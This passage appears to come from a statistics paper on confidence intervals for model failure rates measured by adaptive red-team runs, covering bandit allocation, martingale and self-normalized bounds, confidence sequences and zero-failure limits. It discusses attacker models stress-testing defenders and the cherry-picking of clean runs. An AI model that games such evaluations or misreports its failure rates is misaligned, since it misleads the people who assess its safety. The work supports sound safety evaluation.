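Normal errors require a further condition, which Lai and Wei call stability. As Khamaru and Zhang (2024) state it in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, there must be matrices $B_n$, the same in every run, such that $B_n^{-1}G_n$ converges in probability to the identity matrix. The amount of information can therefore grow at any rate that is predictable before the run begins.

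For a single category of prompts with a common failure probability, let $x_i$ be 1 if prompt $i$ belongs to the category and 0 otherwise. Then $G_n$ is just the number $N_n$ of queries in the category. The smallest and largest eigenvalues are both $N_n$, and $\log N_n$ is always much smaller than $N_n$ when $N_n$ is large, so the consistency condition reduces to $N_n\to\infty$. The observed failure rate converges to the true one as long as the tester keeps coming back to the category, however rarely. (The comparison with the logarithm matters when inputs overlap, for example if a regression includes both topic and attack style and the tester hardly ever varies one without the other.)

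Stability here means that $N_n/n^\star\to1$ in probability for some non-random sequence $n^\star$ that grows without limit. Khamaru and Zhang prove in a few lines that this is enough. They divide the sum of the surprises in the category by $\sigma\sqrt{n^\star}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one outcome. The conditional variances then add up to $N_n/n^\star$, which converges to one, so the martingale central limit theorem applies. Because this ratio converges to a constant, $n^\star$ can be replaced by the observed count $N_n$ using Slutsky's theorem.

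*Allocation Stability and Wald Inference under Variance-Aware UCB* (2024) examines whether stable counts are necessary for a normal limit. In general they aren't. In Bibaut and Kallus's design with a short exploration phase, an arm's final count depends on chance, but Hall and Heyde's Theorem 3.2 still gives a normal limit for the arm's Studentized average. Stability is a stricter condition than the theorem requires, but it is easier to check. If the count is nearly the same in every run, it can't depend on the estimate's error, and that dependence caused the problem in the previous section. When software picks the prompts, the evaluator can run it repeatedly on simulated responses to see how much the counts vary.

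*Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) uses an example from Lai and Wei in which the estimate converges but its errors aren't normal. Each input is the previous outcome, $x_i=y_{i-1}$, and the true coefficient is 1, so the outcomes form a random walk. The estimate converges because the sum of the squared inputs goes to infinity. But that sum grows faster the further the walk is from zero, and the walk is made up of the accumulated errors in the outcomes. The total information therefore depends on those errors however long the run is, and the limiting distribution isn't normal.

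### Counts under bandit algorithms

Software that divides its queries among several categories is likely to use a bandit algorithm, which balances trying out options against exploiting the best one found so far. Khamaru and Zhang compare two of them on a pair of arms with the same mean, using 5,000 simulated runs. The $\varepsilon$-greedy algorithm picks the arm with the better average most of the time and a random arm with probability $\varepsilon$, here 0.1. The average of an arm was clearly not normal. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm picks the arm $a$ with the largest value of

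$$\bar X_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar X_a$ is the arm's average so far, $n_a$ its count and $T$ the planned number of rounds. Under this rule the average was close to normal. A neglected arm has a small $n_a$ and so a large bonus, which brings the algorithm back to it. Khamaru and Zhang prove that UCB is stable and that arms with nearly equal means get nearly equal counts.

Stable counts can still be very small. For an arm whose mean is lower than the best by $\Delta$, their theorem gives a count of approximately

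$$\left(\frac1{\sqrt{n^\star}}+\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\log T}}\right)^{-2},$$

where $n^\star$ is the count of the best arm. In the two-half bank, $\Delta=0.60-0.02=0.58$. With 2,000 queries, UCB would send about 34 to the sturdy half, and with a million queries about 81. At a failure rate of 2%, those 81 queries produce 1.6 expected failures. The theorem guarantees that the interval for the sturdy half will eventually have correct coverage, but no realistic budget gets anywhere near that point.

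Small changes to the algorithm can also destroy stability. *Allocation Stability and Wald Inference* simulated 3,000 runs, each a million rounds long, of a version of UCB that accounts for each arm's variance. The results suggest that the number of times the best arm is chosen may not follow any non-random sequence. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) credits Fan and Glynn with proving that Thompson sampling, another common algorithm, is stable, but their proof assumes that one arm is strictly the best. That assumption fails if the two most effective attack styles work equally well.

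A human red-teamer doesn't follow an algorithm at all, so there is nothing to prove stable or to simulate.

### An exponential supermartingale

The alternative is a bound that holds for every possible tester. As before, $S_n$ is the sum of the surprises $d_t=Y_t-p_t$, so $S_n/n$ is the error in the path rate. Pick any number $\lambda$ and define

$$M_n(\lambda)=\exp\left(\lambda S_n-\frac{\lambda^2 n}{8}\right).$$

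This quantity starts at 1, and round $t$ multiplies it by $\exp(\lambda d_t-\lambda^2/8)$. Given the history, $d_t$ has mean zero and takes only the values $1-p_t$ and $-p_t$, which are 1 apart. By Hoeffding's lemma, any such variable satisfies $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda d_t}]\le e^{\lambda^2/8}$, so the multiplier has a conditional mean of at most 1. The quantity is therefore a supermartingale, a process that never rises on average given the history. The argument does not depend on how the tester chose the prompt.

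De la Peña and colleagues, in their 2007 survey, build the general theory on one condition, which they call the canonical assumption:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\lambda A-\tfrac12\lambda^2B^2\right)\right]\le1 .$$

Here $A$ is the error and $B^2$ is some measure of accumulated variance. In our case $A=S_n$ and $B^2=n/4$.

A positive variable with mean at most 1 exceeds 20 with probability at most 1/20, by Markov's inequality. For any fixed $\lambda>0$ it follows that, except with probability 5%,

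$$A<\frac{\lambda B^2}{2}+\frac{\log 20}{\lambda}.$$

The best choice is $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log20}/B$, which gives $A<B\sqrt{2\log20}$. But if $B^2$ varies from run to run, we don't know this $\lambda$ beforehand. We can't choose it afterwards, because the largest of many variables with mean 1 can have a mean far above 1.

In 1999 de la Peña dealt with a random $B^2$ by considering only runs that accumulate enough variance. If the canonical assumption holds for all $\lambda$, then for any $x,z>0$ fixed in advance,

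$$\mathbb{P}\left(\frac{A}{B^2}>x\ \text{ and }\ B^2\ge z\right)\le e^{-x^2z/2}.$$

The bound covers the random-walk regression in which the normal limit fails. With standard normal noise, the error of the least-squares estimate is exactly $A/B^2$, where $B^2$ is the sum of the squared inputs. Applied in both directions, the bound gives a probability of at most 5% that this sum is at least 1,000 and the estimate is off by more than 0.086. This guarantee provides no interval for a run whose sum stays below 1,000.

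### Averaging over the free parameter

In *Self-normalized processes*, de la Peña, Klass and Lai (2004) remove the need for a threshold. Each $\lambda$ gives a variable with mean at most 1, so any weighted average of these variables also has mean at most 1, provided the weights are fixed in advance. If the weights are spread widely enough, some weight will always be near the $\lambda$ that turns out to be best. They call this pseudo-maximization. The idea goes back to Robbins and Siegmund (1970), where it is known as the method of mixtures.

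Take as weights a normal density with mean zero and variance $1/y^2$, where $y$ is a constant of the evaluator's choosing. The average is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{y}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(\lambda A-\frac{\lambda^2B^2}{2}-\frac{\lambda^2y^2}{2}\right)d\lambda .$$

Completing the square turns the exponent into

$$\frac{A^2}{2(B^2+y^2)}-\frac{B^2+y^2}{2}\left(\lambda-\frac{A}{B^2+y^2}\right)^2.$$

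The first part doesn't contain $\lambda$ and comes out of the integral. The second is a normal curve, whose integral is $\sqrt{2\pi/(B^2+y^2)}$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1+\frac{B^2}{y^2}\right)^{-1/2} e^{A^2/(2B^2+2y^2)}\right]\le1 .$$

The free parameter has gone, and the exponent is nearly $A^2/2B^2$, the value that the forbidden maximization would have given. The price is the factor in front. Markov's inequality now shows that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

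$$|A|<\sqrt{(B^2+y^2)\left(2\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac{B^2+y^2}{y^2}\right)}.$$

For 200 outcomes, $B^2=50$. With $y^2=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{60\times(5.99+1.79)}=21.6$. Dividing by 200 gives an interval of ±10.8 percentage points for the path rate, compared with ±6.9 for the binomial interval. The choice of $y^2$ has little effect, since any value from 1 to 20 gives a half-width between 10.7 and 11.3 points.

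De la Peña and colleagues also derive bounds with simpler formulas, but these are wider. In the same example, one gives ±13.1 points and another ±18.3, so an evaluator with a computer should use the mixture bound directly.

The table compares half-widths in percentage points. The normal interval is calculated at an observed rate of 50%, where it is widest. The middle column uses a single $\lambda$ in each direction, tuned to a sample size fixed in advance.

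| Queries | Normal | Single $\lambda$ | Mixture, $y^2=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 | 19.2 | 24.7 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 20,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Most of the extra width at 200 queries comes from giving up the normal approximation. These comparisons also favor the mixture bound because they assume a failure rate near 50%. At an observed rate of 2%, the binomial interval at 200 queries is ±1.9 points, while the mixture interval is ±10.8 because it always uses $n/4$, the largest variance that $n$ 0/1 outcomes can have. A bound that uses the exact distribution of the outcomes does much better here.

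### Which surprises qualify

Replacing $n/4$ with the realized quadratic variation $Q_n$, which is small when failures are rare, would be natural. Whether the replacement is valid depends on the distribution of the surprises.

| Condition on $d_t$, given the history | Variance term $B^2$ | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| symmetric around zero | $Q_n$ | all $\lambda$ |
| mean zero, finite variance | $\frac13Q_n+\frac23V_n^2$ | all $\lambda$ |
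| mean zero, at most $M$ | $(1+\frac12\lambda_0M)V_n^2$ | $0\le\lambda\le\lambda_0$, with $\lambda_0\le1/M$ |
| mean zero, two values 1 apart | $n/4$ | all $\lambda$ |

The symmetric case requires no moment assumptions, as de la Peña and colleagues emphasize, but the surprise of a 0/1 outcome is symmetric only if $p_t=1/2$. In the sturdy half of the bank, where $p_t=0.02$, the multiplier $\exp(\lambda d_t-\frac12\lambda^2d_t^2)$ with $\lambda=-1$ has a mean of 1.0042. Over 200 rounds this compounds to 2.3, so the 5% guarantee no longer follows. A negative $\lambda$ corresponds to runs with fewer failures than expected. In these runs, $Q_n$ is too small and the Studentized interval makes the model look too safe.

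Adding a share of the predictable variation $V_n^2$ fixes this. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration*, cite the version with one third of $Q_n$ and two thirds of $V_n^2$, which works for any martingale differences with finite variances. They also credit the work of de la Peña, Klass, Lai and Shao in the 2000s, especially the book by de la Peña, Lai and Shao, with laying the foundations of this kind of finite-sample theory. A tester who doesn't know $V_n^2$ can use an upper bound instead. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, do this by assuming a known bound on the conditional variance.

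For 0/1 outcomes that limit is 1/4 per round, and the gain is small. In the run with 150 weak and 50 sturdy prompts, $Q_{200}$ was 36.98, so $B^2$ falls from 50 to 45.7 and the interval narrows from ±10.8 to ±10.4 points. Even this gain would require the $p_t$, which the tester doesn't have.

The third row is Stout's result. It requires only an upper limit on the surprises, so it suits outcomes that are occasionally very low, but it restricts $\lambda$ and gives a bound in only one direction.

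### Why 1.96 is eventually too small

Under continued monitoring, the self-normalized sum passes every fixed limit. The exact statement is the law of the iterated logarithm. De la Peña and colleagues prove a version for martingales whose terms are small compared with their accumulated squares, which surprises of at most 1 always are in the end if $Q_n$ grows without limit. In that case, with probability one,

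$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{S_n}{\sqrt{2\,Q_n\log\log Q_n}}=1 .$$

So $S_n/\sqrt{Q_n}$ keeps returning to values close to $\sqrt{2\log\log Q_n}$. Since $\sqrt{2\log\log Q_n}$ goes to infinity, the ratio must exceed 1.96, or any other constant, infinitely often. But $\sqrt{2\log\log Q_n}$ grows extremely slowly. It is 1.97 when $Q_n$ is 1,000 and 2.29 when $Q_n$ is a million, and it doesn't reach 3 until $Q_n$ is about $10^{39}$. These values describe the ratio's highest peaks in very long runs, and the ratio often passes 1.96 much sooner.

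Letting the multiplier grow at exactly this rate doesn't help either. De la Peña and colleagues describe a gambler who bets one point on each toss of a fair coin and, from the sixteenth toss onwards, stops as soon as the total after $n$ tosses reaches $\sqrt{2n\log\log n}$. The gambler stops with probability one. A boundary has to grow slightly faster to stay uncrossed. The mixture bound does, with a multiplier of 3.06 after 200 rounds and 3.50 after 20,000 in place of 1.96.

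### Confidence sequences

The mixture bound in fact holds in all rounds at once, with no change to the formula. This follows from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If a supermartingale $M_n$ is never negative and starts at 1, then

$$\mathbb{P}\left(M_n\ge\frac1\alpha\ \text{ for some } n\right)\le\alpha .$$

To see why, suppose we stop the process when it first reaches $1/\alpha$. It can't rise on average, so its expected value when we stop is still at most 1. Its value is at least $1/\alpha$ in every run that gets there, so at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs can do so.

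For each $\lambda$, $M_n(\lambda)$ is a supermartingale of this kind, and so is its average over $\lambda$. Applying Ville's inequality instead of Markov's gives the same interval formula in every round, and the probability that any interval in the run misses its target is at most 5%. A series of intervals with this property is called a confidence sequence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that the property is equivalent to having 95% coverage at every possible stopping time, including times chosen after looking at the full run.

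De la Peña, Lai and Wei target the running average of the conditional means, which they note may itself be random. The observations need not be independent or share a common mean. In an adaptive evaluation, the running average is the path rate. In the 200-query run with an observed rate of 45.5%, the interval runs from 34.7% to 56.3%. It is valid no matter how the tester chose the prompts or why they stopped. It still excludes the bank rate of 31%, because the inequality controls only the noise and does not correct for how the tester selected the prompts.

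The same method works for a single category if rounds spent on other categories leave $M_n(\lambda)$ unchanged. For the tester who may leave a category after 100 of 1,000 planned queries, the ordinary interval missed the true rate 9.5% of the time. The confidence sequence misses it at most 5% of the time, whatever rule the tester follows, but it is wider. Its half-width is 15.9 percentage points instead of 9.0 after 100 queries, and 4.9 instead of 2.8 after 1,000. It stays valid even if the tester's choices make variance accumulate slowly, because its width depends on the number of queries in the category and not on their variance.

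Garivier (2013), in *Informational Confidence Bounds for Self-Normalized Averages and Applications*, builds such bounds another way, for averages over a number of observations that depends on their values, as in bandit problems. Garivier divides the possible counts into ranges of exponentially increasing length and uses a separate $\lambda$ for each, instead of averaging over $\lambda$. The simplest of these bounds gives ±21 points for 100 queries out of a planned 1,000, so the mixture is better here. Garivier uses the technique to show that allowing for a random count increases the error probability by only a logarithmic factor, compared with a factor of $n$ from treating every possible count separately.

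A boundary that grows at nearly the rate of the iterated logarithm can still be wider than the mixture in practice. Howard and colleagues give one with a simple formula, and for 0/1 outcomes it is ±14.3 points after 200 queries and ±1.5 after 20,000, wider than the mixture both times. They report that a suitably tuned confidence sequence stays within twice the width of the ordinary normal interval over five orders of magnitude of sample size. That seems a moderate increase in width for the freedom to stop at any time, at least when failures are common.

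### Normal width with a finite-sample guarantee

All these bounds are wider than the normal interval even in very long runs. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada, 2026) gives an interval with at least 95% coverage at every planned sample size, without assuming independence or variance stabilization. If the data are independent draws from one distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, its endpoints also approach those of the normal interval, $\bar Y\pm1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, as $n$ grows. The method requires a known bound $s$ on the spread of the observations, which is $s=1/2$ for 0/1 outcomes.

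Part of the construction corrects the compounding excess that $Q_n$ produced in the sturdy half. For small $\lambda$ the excess is at most proportional to $|\lambda|^3$, so the construction subtracts a term $\gamma s^3|\lambda|^3$ from the exponent in each round, with $\gamma\approx0.39$. In a run of length $n$ the useful values of $\lambda$ are of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the total of the $n$ corrections is of order $n\times n^{-3/2}=1/\sqrt n$, which tends to zero as the run gets longer. Earlier methods used a correction proportional to $\lambda^2$, whose total does not tend to zero. A further step replaces the deviations from the unknown mean with deviations from the average of the earlier observations, which the evaluator can compute.

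This yields an interval of about $2.72\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. To reduce 2.72 to 1.96, they use a second supermartingale that tracks the probability that a normal random walk, starting from the current sum, would finish beyond a given cutoff. They use the first $\sqrt n$ observations as a pilot sample to set a variance budget, then subtract each later observation's squared deviation from it. Finally, they split the error probability between the two constructions and report the shorter interval.

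The budget also explains why this result doesn't contradict the counterexample to Saco's theorem. In the counterexample, the platform lowered the variance after a large early error, which made the Studentized interval too narrow in those runs. Here the pilot fixes the main part of the normal-type width in advance, so that part doesn't shrink if the run uses less variance than budgeted. If the run uses noticeably more, the interval switches to a much wider fallback. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada guarantee the normal width only for independent, identically distributed data, and state that they don't prove a normal limit for Studentized statistics under arbitrary adaptation.

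The intervals are still wide at practical sample sizes. The tests covered six distributions at sample sizes from 100 to 10,000, and the normal-type construction did not give the shorter result in any of the 450,000 intervals. For the distribution equivalent to a 10% failure rate, the average half-width works out at ±3.6 percentage points with 1,000 observations, compared with ±1.9 for the normal interval, and at ±1.0 with 10,000, compared with ±0.6. Coverage at the nominal 95% level was never below 99.7%.

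The guarantee also assumes that every observation has the same conditional mean $\mu$ given the past, which rules out most red-team runs. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada write that they don't assert coverage for "an average of varying conditional means". Uniform random draws from a bank of prompts satisfy the assumption, but a tester who moves from prompts with a 2% failure rate to prompts with a 60% failure rate violates it.

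The first of the two constructions seems to remain valid under this change, though they don't claim this. Its key inequality compares each observation with the average of the earlier ones, and it holds however far that average is from the current conditional mean, as long as the history determines the gap. One can therefore replace $\mu$ by $p_t$ in each round, and the interval then covers the average failure probability over all rounds after the pilot sample. The second construction doesn't remain valid, because it tests one candidate mean at a time and requires every observation to be centred on that mean. The multiplier for the path rate in long runs is therefore 2.72 instead of 1.96.

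## Does the guarantee cover the failure rate of a red-team run?

In a typical red-team run, a person or a model reads the earlier answers, writes the next prompt, and continues until the time or the budget runs out. Nobody draws prompts from a bank, so there are no selection probabilities, and the failure rate changes from prompt to prompt. Without further assumptions, the run can measure only the path rate. Whether the Studentized interval covers that rate 95% of the time depends on which conditions of the limit theorems hold.

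### The conditions one by one

The errors around the path rate form a martingale by construction, and no single term can dominate because a surprise is never larger than 1. Both conditions hold for every red-team run with pass/fail grades.

Saco also requires the sum of the conditional variances to be at least some positive constant times the number of rounds. In an adaptive experiment on a website, noisy outcomes and treatment probabilities kept away from 0 and 1 ensure this, but nothing guarantees it in a red-team run. A constant failure probability of 0.1% satisfies the condition, but 2,000 queries then produce only about two failures, too few for the normal approximation. If the tester runs out of weaknesses and spends the rest of the run on prompts that the model always refuses, the condition fails.

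When a model writes the prompts, the variance also depends on where we end the history. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker model against a defender that answered at temperature zero. If the history includes the attacker's prompt, the outcome is practically fixed, so the path rate practically equals the observed rate and needs no error bar. If we instead end the history just before the attacker writes the prompt, $p_t$ is the attacker's current chance of writing a prompt that succeeds, and the variance is no longer close to zero. The martingale argument works for both definitions, but the second measures the attacker rather than a list of prompts. With a human tester, the second definition would require us to treat the person's next idea as a random draw.

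The last condition is that the quadratic variation settles, or at least that its final value is nearly independent of the errors. Bibaut and Kallus describe the first version as a requirement that the conditional variances be predictable, and nobody can predict how a tester will react to answers the model hasn't given yet. A single run can't confirm either version, because it produces only one value of $Q_n/n$. Even if the running variance levels off in one run, it might level off at a different value in a repeat, and that value might depend on the errors in the run.

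In Tava's experiment, three runs with the same settings but different random seeds had success rates of 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%. In each run, the attacker wrote 36,864 prompts during training and was updated 24 times based on which prompts had succeeded. The binomial variances for these success rates, rate × (1 − rate), are 0.22, 0.14 and 0.19. These are only upper limits on the average conditional variance, but they give little reason to expect it to be the same in every run. Studentizing allows the variance to differ between runs. It doesn't help if the runs with low variance have the large errors, and three runs are too few to tell whether they do.

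### The binomial formula is usually too wide

Even if every condition held, the tester would have to use the binomial formula in place of $Q_n$, and that formula also counts the spread of the failure probabilities, $\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n(p_t-\bar p_n)^2$, as noise. In the run with 150 weak and 50 sturdy prompts, the average conditional variance is 0.185 and the spread adds 0.063, so the reported half-width is 6.9 percentage points when 6.0 would be enough. If the errors are approximately normal, the wider interval covers the path rate in 97.7% of runs instead of 95%.

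An evaluator who can send every prompt twice, in fresh conversations, can estimate the smaller variance. The two responses to a prompt get different grades with probability $2p_t(1-p_t)$, so half the share of pairs with different grades estimates the average conditional variance. In the example, about 37% of the pairs would get different grades.

The extra width can offset some of the increase in error rate that adaptivity causes. In the earlier example, the tester may switch from weak to sturdy prompts after a tenth of the run, and an interval based on $Q_n$ missed the path rate 6.4% of the time. In runs that switch, the mix of prompts makes the binomial standard error 31% larger than the one from $Q_n$. Using the binomial formula lowers the overall error rate to about 5.1%, almost the nominal level.

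This protection depends on some prompts having a substantial failure probability. If no $p_t$ exceeds some number $m$, the spread is at most $m$ times the path rate, so it is negligible relative to that rate when $m$ is small. If the tester follows the same rule, but the first prompts fail 2% of the time and the later ones never do, the binomial standard error is only 1% too large. In runs long enough for the normal approximation to hold, the interval then misses 9.3% of the time.

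A single category in which all prompts are equally difficult gets no protection. The spread in difficulty is zero, so the binomial formula gives the correct variance, and the tester who may leave the category early still gets an error rate of 9.5%. A conservative interval for the whole run therefore doesn't guarantee that category-level intervals are safe.

### A bound that needs no limit theorem

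For pass/fail outcomes, we can avoid the doubtful conditions altogether and still use the fact that rare failures have a small variance. Pick a number $a$ before the run. Since $Y_t$ is 1 with probability $p_t$ and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{aY_t}\mid\text{history}\right]=1+p_t(e^a-1).$$

If we divide $e^{aY_t}$ by this expression, the result has a conditional mean of exactly one. So does the product over all rounds,

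$$M_n=\prod_{t=1}^n\frac{e^{aY_t}}{1+p_t(e^a-1)} .$$

For example, with $a=-0.38$ and a weak prompt, a failure multiplies the product by 0.844 and a pass multiplies it by 1.234. The average multiplier is $0.6\times0.844+0.4\times1.234=1$. The product becomes large only if the model passes more often than expected from its failure probabilities.

*Interactive Learning with Pricing for Optimal and Stable Allocations in Markets* (2022) proves the same property for any outcome whose exponential has a finite mean. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a product of this form, with one fixed probability instead of the changing $p_t$, to decide when to interrupt an AI agent.

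The $p_t$ in the denominator are unknown, but we can replace them all by their average. The logarithm of $1+p(e^a-1)$ is a concave function of $p$, so its average over the $p_t$ is at most its value at $\bar p_n$. The replacement can therefore only make the denominator larger and the fraction smaller. Writing $K$ for the number of failures, we get

$$\frac{e^{aK}}{\left(1+\bar p_n(e^a-1)\right)^n}\le M_n .$$

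By Markov's inequality, $M_n$ reaches 40 with probability at most 2.5%, which matches the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. For negative $a$, solving for the path rate gives

$$\bar p_n<\frac{1-e^{(aK-\log 40)/n}}{1-e^a}.$$

With 50 failures in 1,000 queries, the new interval runs from 3.3% (using $a=0.38$) to 7.1% (using $a=-0.38$). The binomial interval is narrower, from 3.6% to 6.4%, but the new one holds for any tester and any sample size. The mixture bound from the previous section, which always allows for the largest possible variance, would put the upper limit at 9.9%.

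Like $\lambda$ in the previous section, $a$ must stay fixed once the run begins. A reasonable choice is $-\sqrt{2\log 40/k}$, where $k$ is the number of failures the evaluator expects. The table shows what happens if the evaluator plans for 50 failures and gets a different number.

| Failures in 1,000 queries | Upper end of binomial interval | Upper limit with $a=-0.38$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.2% |
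| 10 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| 200 | 22.5% | 24.2% |

A poor guess costs some width, mainly when there are far fewer failures than expected, but never the guarantee.

Part of the extra width comes from allowing the tester to adapt. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, consider independent trials whose probabilities may differ but don't depend on earlier outcomes, as with a fixed list of prompts. For 50 failures in 1,000, their formula gives an upper limit of 6.5%, the same as the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. They also prove that no valid upper limit that rises with the number of failures can be lower. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014) had already derived optimal one-sided intervals for this problem.

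Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give a more general method that constructs intervals for the average conditional mean of any scores between 0 and 1, not only pass or fail outcomes. The method compares each score with a prediction made beforehand, so the intervals are narrower when the scores are predictable. It would suit a severity score that varies little between responses. It is less suited to rare failures, because the penalty for a wrong prediction rises steeply as the error approaches 1. In the example with 50 failures, a version with a single parameter gives an upper limit of about 8.0%, even when both the parameter and the prediction are tuned to the data.

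Ville's inequality also applies to $M_n$, so the limit computed with the same $a$ is valid for all rounds simultaneously. A tester who stops after 700 queries, for any reason, can use the formula with $n=700$.

### Zero observed failures

If the model passes every time, the Studentized interval shrinks to the single point 0%. Saco calls inference in this case "uninformative" and recommends reporting a problem with the design or the measurement. That advice suits a website experiment, where identical outcomes suggest a fault. In a safety evaluation, a clean run is the result developers hope for, and it contains information about the failure rate.

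To extract it, let $a$ go to minus infinity. A single failure then makes the product zero, and each pass multiplies it by $1/(1-p_t)$. If there were no failures at all, Markov's inequality with a 5% error probability gives

$$(1-\bar p_n)^n\ge\prod_{t=1}^n(1-p_t)>\frac1{20},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar p_n<1-20^{-1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

After 200 clean queries, the path rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence, no matter how the tester chose the prompts. This is the "rule of three" that statisticians use for independent trials. No smaller upper limit would be valid, because a model with a constant failure probability of $1-20^{-1/n}$ produces a clean run of $n$ queries 5% of the time.

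Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations. With no failures in 200 queries, the upper limit is 1.9% for the Wilson interval and 1.8% for the Bayesian one. Both derivations assume independent questions with one common failure rate, but both limits are above 1.5%, so they remain valid at the 95% level for an adaptive run with no failures.

An evaluator who doesn't know whether to expect any failures can prepare for both outcomes by averaging the product for $a=-0.38$ with the product for $a\to-\infty$. The average still has an expected value of one. If it stays below 40, each product stays below 80, so we replace $\log 40$ with $\log 80$. For 1,000 queries, the upper limit is then 0.44% after no failures and 7.3% after 50.

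The 95% guarantee means that at most 5% of all runs are clean and also have a path rate above the limit. It doesn't mean that 95% of clean runs have a path rate below the limit. Suppose every prompt fails 3% of the time and each run has 100 queries. Only 4.8% of runs are clean, but all of them give a limit of 2.95%, just below the true rate. A developer who repeats the test up to 15 times and publishes only a clean run has a better than even chance of publishing a limit that is too low.

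The limit is also high when there are few attempts. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a defence against an adaptive attacker driven by a separate model, and none of 12 attempts to authorize an action succeeded. By itself, this result only shows that the average success probability of those attempts was below 22%. The paper also provides a formal guarantee, checked by exhaustive enumeration.

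A clean run of any length puts no upper limit on the failure rate for prompts the tester never sent. In the two-half bank, a tester who sends 100 sturdy prompts gets a clean run 13% of the time. The upper limit of 2.95% is then correct for the path rate of 2% but is far below the bank rate of 31%. If a tester sends 200 of the 1,000 prompts in another bank and sees no failures, the other 800 might all fail, so the bank rate could be as high as about 80%.

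The limit also applies to the bank if the tester's prompts were at least as likely to cause failures as the average prompt in it. This is often plausible, since the tester was looking for failures. But it is an assumption about the tester's skill, and a run with no failures gives little evidence for it, because an unskilled tester may find no failures even in an unsafe model.

### Stopping at the first success

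Red-teamers often pursue a goal until one attempt succeeds and then move on to another. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a failure. The path rate is 10% in every run, wherever it stops. If the failure comes at query $N$, the observed rate is $1/N$, and its expected value is

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac1k\times0.1\times0.9^{k-1}=\frac{0.1\times\log 10}{0.9}\approx25.6\% .$$

The surprises still sum to zero on average, but the average failure rate across runs is too high because the positive sums from short runs are divided by fewer queries than the negative sums from long runs. One run in ten succeeds on the first query and so has a failure rate of 100%. A budget of ten attempts per goal hardly changes the result, which becomes 23.5% if goals without a success count as 0%.

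An evaluator who averages the observed failure rates of many such goals will therefore report about two and a half times the true rate. Dividing the total number of failures by the total number of queries avoids this bias, as it does for the tools that stop by themselves.

The binomial interval for a single goal contains 10% only if the first success comes between query 2 and query 29, which happens 85% of the time. In most of the misses, the first query succeeds and the interval has zero width at 100%. In the rest, the first success comes at query 30 or later and the upper end of the interval is below 10%.

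We can find a valid lower limit without assuming that the failure probabilities $p_t$ are equal. The chance that a failure occurs while the running total of the $p_t$ is at most 5% is itself at most 5%, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the chances in each round. So, with 95% confidence, the total exceeds 5% by the first failure, and the path rate is above $0.05/N$. If the first failure comes at query 20, the lower limit is only 0.25%.

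Even a fixed list of prompts doesn't allow a better limit, although this one looks extremely weak. Bancal and Sekatski prove that $0.05/n$ is also the highest valid lower limit when exactly one of $n$ independent trials produces a failure. The Clopper-Pearson limit, about $0.0513/n$, is slightly too high if the failure probability may differ between prompts. In the worst case, one prompt has a 5% chance of causing a failure and the others have none.

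One successful attack therefore reveals little about how often the model fails. It does show that the model can fail, which may be all the tester wanted to know. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teamers often use their findings as an "existence proof" without trying to estimate a rate.

Larger projects can have the same problem when someone looks at the results before deciding to stop. Tava ended training after 12 rounds, partly for budget reasons. The decision came after a check showed that the main measurement, the variety of the attacker's prompts, had fallen below its target in all three runs, so Tava describes the reported intervals as "nominal". But the final measurement used new prompts that the attackers wrote after the decision, so the responses to them couldn't have influenced it. A red-team project can do the same for a failure rate by deciding to stop and then collecting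 a last batch of a size fixed in advance. This batch measures the failure rate at that point, not the average over the run.

### Dropping or regrading responses afterwards

All the bounds for the path rate require that the decision to count a round doesn't depend on the response in that round. Saco assumes that the analyst fixes the set of scored rounds before collecting data, and notes that the argument also works if each decision depends only on earlier rounds. In a red-team run, the decision may also depend on the text of the prompt, since the tester has the prompt before the model answers.

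Tava's rule for excluding prompts meets this requirement. The rule kept only prompts that had 20 to 1,499 characters and did not begin with a stock refusal by the attacker model. After training began, it excluded at most 2.9% of the prompts in any test batch. Because the rule does not depend on the defender's response, the remaining outcomes still differ from their failure probabilities by martingale differences.

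Now suppose a tester reads the responses and removes some that don't seem to count, for example because the model misunderstood the request. If every prompt fails 10% of the time and the tester drops a third of the passes, the expected failure rate among the remaining responses is about

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times\frac23}\approx14.3\% .$$

An interval around this rate is correct for a different target, the probability of failure given that the tester keeps the response. This target at least has a clear meaning if the tester follows a written rule that someone else could apply. If the tester decides case by case, the target depends on that person's judgement. If the tester chooses between rules after seeing the totals, no interval here applies.

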